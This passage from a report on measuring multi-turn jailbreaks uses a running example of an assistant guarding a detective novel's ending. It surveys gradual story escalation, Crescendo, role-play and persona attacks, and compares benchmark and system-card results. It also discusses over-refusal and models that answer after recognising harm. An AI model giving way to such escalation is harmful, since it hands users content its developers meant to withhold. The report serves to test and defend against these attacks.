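These accounts can all be partly right. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the first-token pattern mathematically from models' tendency to continue a text as it began. On this theory, training mostly changes the opening of a reply because this tendency leaves training little influence over the rest. The derivation covers positions within one reply and does not show that the same effect holds across a conversation.

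The explanations make different predictions about the detective novel. If the problem lies in the first few words of a reply, the assistant should refuse more often when it must begin each reply with a short comment outside the story, before the cook speaks. If the cause is consistency, that comment should matter less than the clues, and the assistant should refuse more readily when the reader starts a new scene in which the cook heard nothing. If the cause is the number of attempts, five unrelated requests for the murderer's name should work about as well as five turns of the story. If the main problem is coverage, training the assistant to protect the endings of other novels in long, slowly built scenes should help it protect this one, even if those scenes include no cook or constable.

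## How should a held-out multi-turn test be run?

Suppose the publisher has trained its assistant on one-shot framings. It then runs a held-out test, which uses a kind of material left out of training to see whether the training generalised. New one-shot framings extract the murderer's name 5% of the time, while ten-turn stories extract it 40% of the time. The training seems not to have carried over to multi-turn conversations.

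But a reader who made ten one-shot attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

The assistant might therefore refuse as reliably at turn ten as at turn one, and the stories might succeed more often only because they offer ten chances. The 40% is weak evidence that escalation itself works until the publisher has given one-shot framings the same number of chances.

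### Counting the chances

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that single-turn attacks succeeded 35% of the time and five-turn attacks 86%, and attributes the increase to gradual steering of the conversation. But if five single-turn attempts were independent and each had a 35% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 88%, so the two figures alone don't show that the conversation added anything.

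Role-play has a similar problem. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions, such as a friend or a partner, while another model played a user who pressed them towards a particular harmful behaviour. The average failure rate rose from 9.80% in one-turn conversations to 28.14% in seven-turn ones. If each model had faced seven independent chances to fail, each at its own one-turn rate, the average would have been about 44%. Only MiniMax-M3 failed more often over seven turns than this calculation predicts, and only slightly (18.45% against 17.0%).

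These calculations give upper limits when the attempts repeat the same framing. If five framings in a hundred always work and the others never do, the average success rate is 5%, and trying each framing ten times still gives 5%, not the calculated 40.1%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the chance of success varies from prompt to prompt. The publisher can't calculate what the extra attempts would have achieved, so it has to run them.

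Repeated attempts alone can produce a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that made the replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge.

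### What a common budget changed

*MT-JailBench*, released in May 2026, is the main evidence on how much attempt budgets matter. It tested five published multi-turn methods, including Crescendo, on 159 HarmBench behaviours. None of the five is specifically a storytelling method, so the results concern escalation in general.

Each method first ran with the settings from its own paper, for up to 50 interactions. An interaction is one message to the model and its reply, and retries count toward the limit. The researchers then limited every method to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they recounted the successes, accepting only those on which three automated judges agreed.

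| Method | GPT-4o, original budget and judge | GPT-4o, ten interactions | GPT-4o, three judges agree | GPT-4o, both changes | GPT-5, original budget and judge | GPT-5, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
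| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |

ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-4o fell by more than half when its budget shrank. It normally switches to a new approach when one fails, and the smaller budget left it few chances to do so. Crescendo's success rate rose by five points, which could easily be chance on 159 behaviours. The budget had little effect on Foot-in-the-Door, but its success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree.

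Together, the two changes also reordered the methods. On GPT-4o, Crescendo went from fourth place to first. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 11.3%, and X-Teaming had the highest score at 25.2%. Differences between the scores in the original papers therefore reflect budgets and judges more than which way of building a conversation works best.

A limit of ten interactions makes the comparison fair, but real users can start again as often as they like, so it doesn't measure what a determined user could do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting the success rate both per attempt and cumulatively, along with what the tester does after an early success. For the publisher's assistant, that could mean reporting how many endings leaked after one, five, ten and 50 messages. The message count should include messages that the assistant refused and the tester then edited, as in Crescendo's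 backtracking.

### Who decides that a reply failed?

Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss real failures, and they raise false alarms over safe replies. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the two combine:

measured rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Suppose one-shot framings and stories each succeed 40% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies to one-shot framings but only 60% of those inside stories, the measured success rates would be 39% and 27%, and stories would look 12 points safer even though they are equally dangerous.

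Fiction can cause this kind of error. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took harmful replies that automated judges had correctly flagged and presented the same text as a line of dialogue from a thriller. Three general chat models acting as judges changed their verdict to "safe" in 41–60% of cases, compared with 1.5% for a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies. The three chat models were small, and two of their figures rest on 47 and 16 replies, but a test of story escalation should check for this problem before anything else.

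The choice of judge can change the measured jailbreak rate more than tenfold, even when the attacks don't use fiction. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million replies from one small model, and one counted 4.4% as successful jailbreaks and the other 0.3%. *ShallowDefend* found only moderate correlation between judges and reports its results under several of them.

Requiring several judges to agree removes many false alarms, but the judges can all make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The judges did little better than chance on average, and for some behaviours they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The humans labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, so these were probably harder cases than usual.

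The three-judge figures in *MT-JailBench* may also be too low for some methods. A method that stops as soon as its own lenient judge reports success leaves its remaining turns unused, and a stricter judge might have made it continue until it actually succeeded. *MT-JailBench* suggests that some judges may fit their own method too closely. The judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door usually gave similar success rates, but on Foot-in-the-Door attacks the Chain of Attack judge reported less than half the rate that the Foot-in-the-Door judge did.

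False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and one flag is enough to count as a failure, a perfectly safe assistant will appear to fail in 9.6% of ten-turn conversations. To correct for these errors, people should label a sample of replies from every condition without knowing which condition each came from. The publisher could then report how many failures the judge caught and how many of its flags were correct, with separate figures for stories and one-shot framings.

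The detective novel makes judging easier because the correct answer is known. A program can search for the murderer's name, and a person with the list of suspects can count how many the assistant has ruled out.

### A crossed test for gradual stories

A 40% success rate on new gradual stories could mean that the assistant can't handle gradual delivery, or that it can't handle new framings even in a single request. To tell which, the publisher should vary both the delivery and the framing. For example, if the training data includes one-shot requests for the ghost's testimony but nothing about a cook, the publisher should test both the ghost and the cook stories, each as a single request and as a gradual story.

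| | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Framing seen in training | The ghost names the murderer at the inquest | The inquest hears one witness after another until the ghost speaks |
| Framing not seen in training | The cook tells the constable whom she heard | The kitchen scene, from the teacups to the cook's last sentence |

The test should use new wording throughout, so that the assistant can't simply recognise a training prompt. Three assistants with different weaknesses might then produce these invented success rates:

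| Weakness | Seen, one message | New, one message | Seen, several turns | New, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual delivery | 3% | 5% | 36% | 38% |
| New framings | 3% | 33% | 5% | 38% |
| Only the combination | 3% | 5% | 6% | 38% |

A test using only new gradual stories would give all three the same score, although they need different training. The first needs practice with conversations, and the second needs more varied framings, which could still be one-shot. The publisher should also run all four conditions on the assistant as it was before training, a baseline the Scale AI study lacked.

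The forbidden material in the test should also be new. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), whose paper is also called *TRACE* but is unrelated to Li and colleagues' theoretical work, divided 300 harmful behaviours into 180 for training and validation and 120 for the final test. They generated training conversations with five attack methods and added two more for the test. The publisher could similarly set aside some of its novels for the test, so that the assistant can't pass just by having learned never to mention a particular colonel.

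A new attack method can still resemble the ones used in training. One of the two methods Miah and colleagues added was Foot-in-the-Door, which relies on gradual escalation, and their training had explicitly taught the model to look for that. Likewise, the publisher should not count a butler's testimony as a new framing if the training data already contains many testimonies from housemaids.

### Four controls

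The crossed design shows where the assistant fails, but it needs four controls to help explain why.

One check is to ask for the ending with no earlier conversation. If the assistant answers a plain question about the murderer, there was no refusal for the story to overcome, and that novel shouldn't count as evidence of escalation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which measures how long models stick to correct answers under pressure, uses a similar rule and keeps only conversations that begin with a correct answer. Skipping this check can distort a test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could answer without doing anything wrong.

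The publisher should also send the story's last message by itself in a new conversation. "Let the cook finish her sentence" means little without the earlier kitchen scene, so if the assistant still names the murderer, that scene can't be the cause.

Another control puts the whole history into one message, because Gibbs and colleagues found that identical content can give different results in one message than in several. Unlike the merged requests in *DailySafe*, this message has to include the assistant's replies, which contain most of the clues. If the merged version works as well as the original, the danger comes from the accumulated text.

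The publisher also needs to allow as many one-shot attempts as the story can use messages, which is 20 for a five-turn story with up to three retries per turn. Some attempts should repeat the same framing and others should reword it, since *EvalSafetyGap* notes that near-duplicates and adapted attempts add up differently. The publisher can conclude that conversation gives an attacker an advantage only if the story beats the more successful of these two approaches.

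The last control uses innocent stories of equal length, with two possible endings. In one, the cook spends five turns working up to naming the guest who broke the teapot. An assistant that refuses to let her finish is reacting to the suspense, and its good score on the murder stories may partly reflect over-refusal. Miah and colleagues built 600 similar conversations for training, in which the earlier turns lead up to a request that sounds risky but is acceptable.

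The other ending follows a story about the garden with a direct question about the murderer, to check whether length alone weakens refusal.

### Fixed scripts and adaptive testers

The publisher can write all the user's messages in advance or let a tester respond to what the assistant writes. *DailySafe* used fixed messages and kept each model's own replies in the history. Scores are easy to compare this way because every model receives the same user messages.

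A fixed script works less well for stories because the assistant's replies can change the plot. If the assistant has the cook blame a bad dream, a scripted question about the step no longer fits the story, and the assistant may pass only for that reason. The publisher could also supply the earlier replies, so that every assistant has the same history at turn five. This tests only the last refusal, and it removes the assistant's chance to take the story somewhere safer.

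Fixed tests also go out of date. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested whether models would abandon a correct answer when the user wrongly insisted it was a mistake. Fixed conversations from early 2024 succeeded in 20.6% of cases on an older Mistral model, but in at most 1.4% on four newer models. A tester that learned from each model's replies and sent two messages succeeded in 20.6–51.6% of cases across all five. Nasr and colleagues likewise warn that reusing known attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is.

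Adaptive testers don't always find more failures. On a second task, which checked whether models remembered a user's preferences, the fixed conversations found more failures in three of the five models. *Beyond Detection* (2026) compared live conversations with finished transcripts in a test of how well models identify scams, which involved neither fiction nor refusal. Some models did better live and others with the transcript, so the publisher can't assume that a fixed test will overstate a model's performance or that it will understate it.

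The attempt budget should include an adaptive tester's preparation. Huang and colleagues' tester needed a few thousand exchanges with each model to learn what worked. On their jailbreaking task, a tester that sent a single message clearly beat the two-message version on four of the five models and roughly matched it on the fifth. The researchers suspect that longer attacks are harder to learn, so the difference may reflect the testers' skill and doesn't show that conversations are safer.

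The model playing the user may also refuse to continue. In *CompanionSafe*, that model's safety filter ended some conversations early, and Liao and colleagues left these out of the results. If the filter mostly stopped the worst conversations, the reported failure rates are too low.

The publisher should therefore use both kinds of test. Fixed histories would show whether the same assistant responds differently when only the delivery changes. Adaptive testers, preferably including some people, would better show how often readers could get the ending.

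### Which turn counts?

A judge can score each reply separately or the trajectory as a whole. Scoring each reply shows where the conversation went wrong but can miss clues that only become clear across several turns. A judge that reads the whole trajectory can catch those clues, but with hindsight it can also blame the assistant for something it couldn't have known. *DailySafe* avoids this by judging each reply only on the evidence available at that turn. In the novel, the assistant knows the ending from the start, so a judge can fairly hold it responsible for a clue at turn three.

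*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues for counting only the final turn when comparing attacks. If success at any of N turns counts, a conversation gets N chances and should be compared with a one-shot attacker given N attempts. Final-turn scoring gives each attack one chance, but it would also pass an assistant that named the murderer at turn four and refused at turn five, after the reader had learned the ending. A publisher concerned about leaks should count success at any turn and compare the result with N one-shot attempts. Reporting the final-turn rate as well would show how much of the difference comes from the extra chances.

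Recording the turn of first failure shows when conversations go wrong, which a single failure rate does not. Of the seven-turn conversations that failed in *CompanionSafe*, 16.42% first failed at turn one and 43.56% after turn three. The overall failure rate was 28.14%, so about 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations failed at turn one, compared with 9.80% of one-turn conversations. The simulated user probably pressed less hard at the start when it had more turns. The first turn of a long test therefore can't replace a separate one-shot test.

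*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) presents first failures as a survival curve, a method that medical researchers use to follow patients. At each turn, the share of conversations still safe is multiplied by

1 − (new failures ÷ conversations still running)

Suppose the publisher starts 100 stories and four fail at turn three. The tester's filter then ends 16 of the remaining 96. Of the 80 that continue, eight fail at turn four, and 18 of the last 72 fail at turn five. The estimated share of stories still safe after turn five is 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.75, or 64.8%, so the estimated failure rate is 35.2%. Counting the 16 interrupted stories as safe would have given 30%. The estimate assumes that those 16 were no more likely to fail than the rest, which is doubtful if dangerous content triggered the filter.

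The risk of failure at each turn, among conversations that haven't yet failed, may also help explain why models fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a harmless test in which models decided minute by minute whether to keep waiting or eat a treat. The risk of giving in stayed low throughout for some models, was highest in the first few minutes for others, and peaked early and again later for a third group. The risk might stay fairly flat under repeated requests but rise during a gradual story. To check whether turn number alone matters, the publisher could send the same revealing question at turn three in some stories and turn eight in others.

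### How large a difference could be chance?

If a test covers 100 behaviours and the success rate is 40%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.096

or about ten percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many behaviours.

Running each behaviour ten times doesn't solve the problem, because ten attempts to get the same ending are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The margin would be three points if all 1,000 conversations were independent, but almost ten if the result depended entirely on the novel. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once researchers account for repeated samples of the same item. The publisher should therefore treat each novel, with all its stories and retries, as one unit.

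Testing every novel in every condition makes differences easier to detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing such paired differences. Suppose gradual stories extract 40 of 100 endings and an equal number of one-shot attempts extract 30. If the two conditions used different novels, the margin of error on the ten-point gap would be about 13 points, so the gap could be chance. If they used the same novels, and 12 endings were extracted only by stories and two only by one-shot attempts, the margin would fall to about seven points, making chance an unlikely explanation.

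*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds checks on the test itself. One compares two samples from the same model, which should show no real difference. Another uses a case with a known effect to confirm that the test can detect it. For this case, the publisher could use a version of the assistant trained to give in at turn five.

The paper also sets in advance the largest difference that will count as no difference. A publisher hoping to show that one-shot training carries over to stories needs this limit, because a test may find no gap only because it was too small. If the limit is five points and the margin of error is seven, the true gap could exceed the limit even when the measured gap is zero.

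## What do multi-turn tests show about recent models?

Multi-turn tests show that attacks carried out over a conversation still succeed against models released in 2025 and 2026, though far more often against some models than others. In one comparison of 15 commercial models, attacks succeeded 7.89% of the time against one model and 88.30% of the time against another. Few of the results are for stories alone, because testers tend to group stories with other kinds of role-play.

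### An early case: GPT-5

In 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak* reported that security researchers at NeuralTrust had gradually built up a fictional story with GPT-5 until it wrote dangerous instructions they had never openly requested. The researchers thought the model had complied partly to stay consistent with the story.

The article describes one test and doesn't give the number of attempts, so it shows that a story could get past GPT-5's refusal training, but not how often. The test also didn't include trying to get the same material with a single message, so it can't show that the gradual build-up was necessary.

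*MT-JailBench* made many more attempts but wasn't specifically about stories. Under equal budgets and stricter judging, its best method jailbroke GPT-5 on only about a quarter of behaviours.

### A benchmark of 10,389 conversations

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger set of multi-turn attacks. They collected harmful aims and existing attack conversations from 14 public datasets and removed near-duplicates. They then trained three small open models to write the user's side of a conversation, pursuing a given aim over two to six turns.

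The researchers tried each new conversation on four open models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, and automated judges assessed the replies. The researchers kept a conversation if at least three quarters of the verdicts were successes. If the verdicts were mixed, they had another model rewrite the conversation and tested it again. They discarded the rest, retrained the attack-writing models on the successes and repeated the process. The finished benchmark has 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 distinct aims.

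The user's messages are fixed in advance, so a later one may refer to help that the model under test declined to give.

Song and colleagues tested five models on the full benchmark, with two automated judges. One was Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, and the other was GPT-4o-mini. They tested GPT-5 on a separate set of 880 conversations, built in the same way but screened on an open OpenAI model. These are the success rates with one attempt per conversation:

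| Model | Judge: Llama Guard | Judge: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 (separate set) | 32.4% | 54.9% |

The judges disagreed most about the DeepSeek model, and neither was reliable there. People who checked a sample of its replies agreed with the GPT judge only 13.4% of the time and with Llama Guard 77.2% of the time, but Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies these reviewers considered harmless. For GPT-4.1-mini, reviewers agreed with the GPT judge 91.3% of the time and with Llama Guard 79.2% of the time.

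The team also sent GPT-5 the user messages from jailbreaks that Scale AI's human testers had written in 2024. The success rate was 8.7% with Llama Guard as the judge and 42.2% with GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear how often these jailbreaks work on GPT-5.

The high rates in the table also reflect how the researchers selected the conversations. The collection they started from succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B only 10.77% of the time, according to Llama Guard. After several rounds of keeping the conversations that worked, the finished benchmark had a success rate of 68.2% according to the same judge. The benchmark is therefore a hard test made of conversations that had already succeeded against similar models, and its rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

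These models also had no special protection. Song and colleagues measured a 62.1% attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B without defences designed for multi-turn attacks. One such defence lowered the rate to 18.1%, and another lowered it to 24.0%.

### The same aims in one message

To test whether using several turns made a difference, Song and colleagues used another program to write single-message attacks with the same harmful aims. They report that the conversations succeeded more often than the single messages, by a margin that grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages had worked least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

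This comparison favours the conversations, because they were screened for success and the paper describes no similar screening for the single messages. The 44.8-point figure may also be too high, because some categories will score low on a first test partly by chance, and choosing the lowest ones makes a rise on the next test more likely, whatever that test is.

A smaller experiment avoids some of these problems. The researchers took 50 harmful prompts unlike those in the benchmark and had their trained models turn each into longer conversations, with no screening described. These are the success rates for the original prompts and for the conversations:

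| Model | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn ones on all three models, but by 13 points at most. The test used only 50 aims, so chance might just explain the rise on Llama and could easily explain the rises on the other two models. Going beyond six turns added little, and on Llama it made the attacks less successful. A model trained to write attacks had also reworked the requests, so better wording could explain part of the rise. For new aims, the evidence that extra turns help is much weaker than the benchmark's headline rates suggest.

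About 36% of the benchmark's conversations are labelled "role and scene manipulation", which covers role-play, invented scenes and allegory. Another 56% are labelled "multi-turn escalation". The scene with the cook and the constable would fit both labels, as it would have in Scale AI's dataset. Song and colleagues don't give a success rate for each label, so their results can't show whether stories work better than other approaches.

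### Cisco's test of commercial models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports single-turn and multi-turn results for 15 commercial models. Both researchers work at Cisco, which sells AI Defense, a security product for AI systems. Cisco used AI Defense to run an earlier study of open models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025). The company has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, but that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

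Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, for example by rewording a refused request or adopting a persona. The researchers tested the models without the filters or system prompts that a finished product might add. These are some of the results:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
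| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, 44 of the 2,006 single prompts succeeded, or 2.19%. The 11.16% is the share of multi-turn attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations in which one did. Across all the models, Conley and Chang counted 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. If each model had an equal share, Opus faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations, and about 52 of the attacks succeeded. Those successes could have come from as few as 11 conversations or as many as 52, which is 11% to 54% of Opus's conversations.

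Giving the attacker more chances could explain much of the rise for Opus. If a multi-turn attack gave five independent chances of 2.19% each, it would succeed 10.5% of the time, close to the measured 11.16%. Extra chances explain less of the rise for GPT-5.4, where five chances of 2.74% each would give 13.0%, about half the measured rate.

The two tests also differed in more than the number of turns. Conley and Chang paired them by model but don't describe matching the individual requests. Results for Amazon's Nova models suggest that the material mattered a great deal. The multi-turn test broke Nova Lite almost 35 percentage points less often than the single prompts did. Giving the same requests more chances should not have lowered that rate, so the single prompts probably included many requests or techniques that were unusually effective against that model.

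The gap between the two columns therefore doesn't measure how much a conversation weakens refusal, but it does show that a publisher can't use single-turn scores to predict how these models will rank in conversations. Nova 2 Lite did much worse than Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, yet it had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models.

The two Grok results are easier to interpret because they come from the same model on the same tests. Turning on reasoning cut the single-turn rate by about 30% and the multi-turn rate by about half. The proportionally larger multi-turn drop could mean that reasoning helps a model resist the pull to stay consistent with its earlier replies, or that it helps the model notice where a conversation is heading. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

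Conley and Chang compared five multi-turn strategies. Across all 15 models, role-play and persona adoption had the highest success rate, at 29.89%, and Crescendo had the lowest, at 20.04%. The model mattered far more than the strategy. Within each strategy, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

This is the most direct evidence in these tests that fiction-like framings still work over several turns. But the role-play category is broader than gradual story escalation. An attacker can assign a persona in the first message and then argue with the model without developing a story. Conversely, a Crescendo attack can use a story. Conley and Chang reused the success labels already in their data and give no figures for their accuracy. If the judge made different mistakes on role-play than on other conversations, those mistakes could account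 for part of the ten-point difference.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's jailbreak tests have changed considerably within a year. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful prompts and graded the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two tests. One uses a fixed set of difficult prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them written by an attacking model that was not used to produce the training data. The other uses automated attackers that adapt their approach to the model's replies over several turns.

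OpenAI's multi-turn test is close to the held-out test the publisher would want. OpenAI did not use the test's attackers in training and describes them as quite different from the ones it did use. GPT-6 Astra resisted them better than earlier models did, which is good evidence that its training carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Like Cisco, OpenAI tested the model without the additional filters that protect its products.

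OpenAI also scores the model over n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The results don't separate story-based attacks from other approaches, so strong overall resistance could hide a weakness to fiction.

The same system card reports gains on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. In these conversations, as in a gradual story, typically no single message reveals the user's intent. But they test whether a model notices signs of danger in what a user writes, and a user who asks for the end of a detective novel gives no such signs.

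Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, while its multi-turn results were about level with those of Mythos 5. Single-turn and multi-turn results can therefore diverge between versions of one developer's model, as they did between the models in Cisco's comparison. Anthropic's summary does not report multi-turn results for stories separately.

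Comparisons over time are difficult even within one company. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn evaluations to reflect new threats and adversarial behaviour. A later model may therefore face a different test from an earlier one, and an unchanged score may mean that the later model has improved. OpenAI warns about comparing its safety scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and data change.

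Comparisons between companies are harder still. Suppose one developer reports that its model resists 99% of individual attacks, and another reports that its model withstands all of a hundred attempts 36.6% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the two models are equally robust, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.366, even though the first looks far safer. The developers also use different attackers, topics and judges, and no simple calculation can correct for those differences.

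OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, described in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both published in November. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 may not hold for these successors. Tests of an underlying model may also not reflect what users encounter. For example, Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so a story on one of those subjects could succeed in a test of the bare model and still fail in the product.

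### What these tests leave unmeasured

None of these tests trains a model on one-shot fiction and then evaluates it on gradual fiction. OpenAI's test with held-out attackers comes closest, but OpenAI doesn't describe its training attacks as single messages or as fiction. If GPT-6 Astra resisted a gradual story, training on one-shot framings might have carried over, or the model might equally have been trained on long conversations already. Outsiders can't tell which by testing the finished model, because they don't know which framings its training included.

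The effect of the story itself also remains unmeasured. A reader could extract the ending of the detective novel without any fiction, by asking for help with a study guide and requesting one more detail about the night of the murder in each message. To learn whether the kitchen scene is more dangerous, a tester would have to seek the same ending in both conversations, with the same number of turns and equally small steps. Cisco's comparison of role-play with Crescendo doesn't do this, because the two strategies differ in much more than whether they use a story.

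The conversations in Song and colleagues' benchmark are also short for collaborative fiction, ending at six turns, or ten in the small extension. Someone writing a novel with the assistant might exchange hundreds of messages, and the harmful request might depend on a detail from the second chapter.

The multi-turn attack rates are also all reported without refusal rates for innocent stories of the same length and shape. Anthropic does report that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on benign requests, and OpenAI reports fewer unnecessary refusals for GPT-6 Astra.

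## Can training close the gap without spoiling ordinary fiction?

A publisher whose assistant refuses harmful one-shot role-play but gives in when a story escalates gradually can retrain it in two ways. It can add whole conversations to the training data, or it can keep the single prompts and change how the model learns from them. Researchers tried both in 2026, and both cut multi-turn failures substantially without eliminating them. The researchers did not test stories separately, and one of the methods made a model refuse about three times as many harmless requests.

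### Training on conversations

*SaFeR-Steer* argues for training on multi-turn conversations, based on tests of Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that read images as well as text. It first tested models trained on existing single-turn safety data. The smaller model passed 73.20% of single-turn safety tests when trained on the TIS dataset and 73.53% when trained on SPA-VL, but only 26.94% and 23.81% of multi-turn tests.

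A model can fail these tests without producing anything harmful. A judge model scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3. To pass, a single-turn reply had to score 3, and a conversation had to average at least 2.8. A safe refusal with a lecture scores 2, and a bare refusal scores 0. A conversation with three perfect replies and one lecturing refusal therefore averages 2.75 and fails.

The untrained model passed 48.30% of single-turn tests but only 12.55% of multi-turn ones. Training on TIS raised the single-turn score by 24.9 points and the multi-turn score by 14.4 points. Some of the benefit therefore carried over to multi-turn conversations, although the score there remained low.

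The researchers then built their own training method around conversations. One model plays the user, another writes careful answers, and the student model learns to imitate the conversations that pass a safety and quality check. In a later stage, a tutor model scores each of the student's replies and writes the next attack in response. The student therefore trains on conversations that include its own earlier replies, which single prompts can't provide.

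The reward for a whole conversation combines the lowest score of any reply with the average:

reward = λ × lowest score + (1 − λ) × average score

Suppose the assistant's five replies in the kitchen scene score 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, because it revealed the back stairs at turn three. The average is 0.8, but with λ at 0.5 the reward is only 0.4. The bad reply therefore lowers the reward well below the average, provided that the tutor notices the clue.

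To see how much the conversations themselves mattered, the researchers trained the smaller model on single-turn or multi-turn data and gave every version the same multi-turn tests:

| Training | Multi-turn safety tests passed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.55% |
| Single-turn, imitation only | 21.77% |
| Single-turn, imitation and reinforcement learning | 17.14% |
| Multi-turn, imitation only | 41.61% |
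| Multi-turn, imitation and reinforcement learning | 55.54% |

Training on conversations didn't reduce single-turn safety. The fully trained model passed 81.84% of the single-turn safety tests, more than the models trained on TIS or SPA-VL.

Many conversations still contained an unsafe reply after training. For the smaller model, the share with at least one unsafe reply fell from 82.06% to 32.18%, while the share with an unsafe final reply fell from 55.65% to 2.55%. Almost all the conversations that still failed therefore ended safely. In the detective novel, such an assistant might narrow the suspects to two before refusing to let the cook finish her sentence.

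The test conversations came from the same production process as the training conversations, which probably makes the result look better than it should. SafeMT, a benchmark from another team, is a better check. On SafeMT, training cut the attack success rate from 25.55% to 6.15% in two-turn conversations, but only from 33.50% to 20.75% in eight-turn ones. The relative reduction fell from about three quarters to just over a third, so the method helped less in the longer conversations that gradual story escalation needs. The results don't separate stories from other attacks.

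### Concentrating on unsettled turns

Many turns in a conversation have an obvious right answer, and training on them teaches the model little. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed TAD-Align, which gives more weight to turns where the model is inconsistent. The researchers had AI models simulate 11,270 conversations, averaging four turns each, and used 7,000 of them for this stage of training.

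For each conversation, the model in training produces eight versions of its replies, and another model scores their safety. The weight of a turn depends on

U = variance of the eight scores × e^(−average score)

A turn gets no extra weight if all eight replies are safe, because the variance is zero. If four are safe and four are not, the variance is high. With scores from 0 to 1, U would then be about 0.15, which gives the turn about 16% more weight than a turn with zero variance.

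Zhu and colleagues intended the formula's second factor to cover turns where the model always fails, but if all eight replies are equally unsafe, the variance is still zero and so is U. An assistant that mentions the back stairs every time in a story would therefore get no extra practice at that turn. The method helps most with turns where the model already refuses some of the time.

Reinforcement learning alone brought only modest gains. The models tended to answer even requests they had identified as harmful, so Zhu and colleagues trained them on 500 examples, about 60% of them refusals, before reinforcement learning. This tendency fits the idea that some multi-turn attacks succeed because the model detects the harm but answers anyway.

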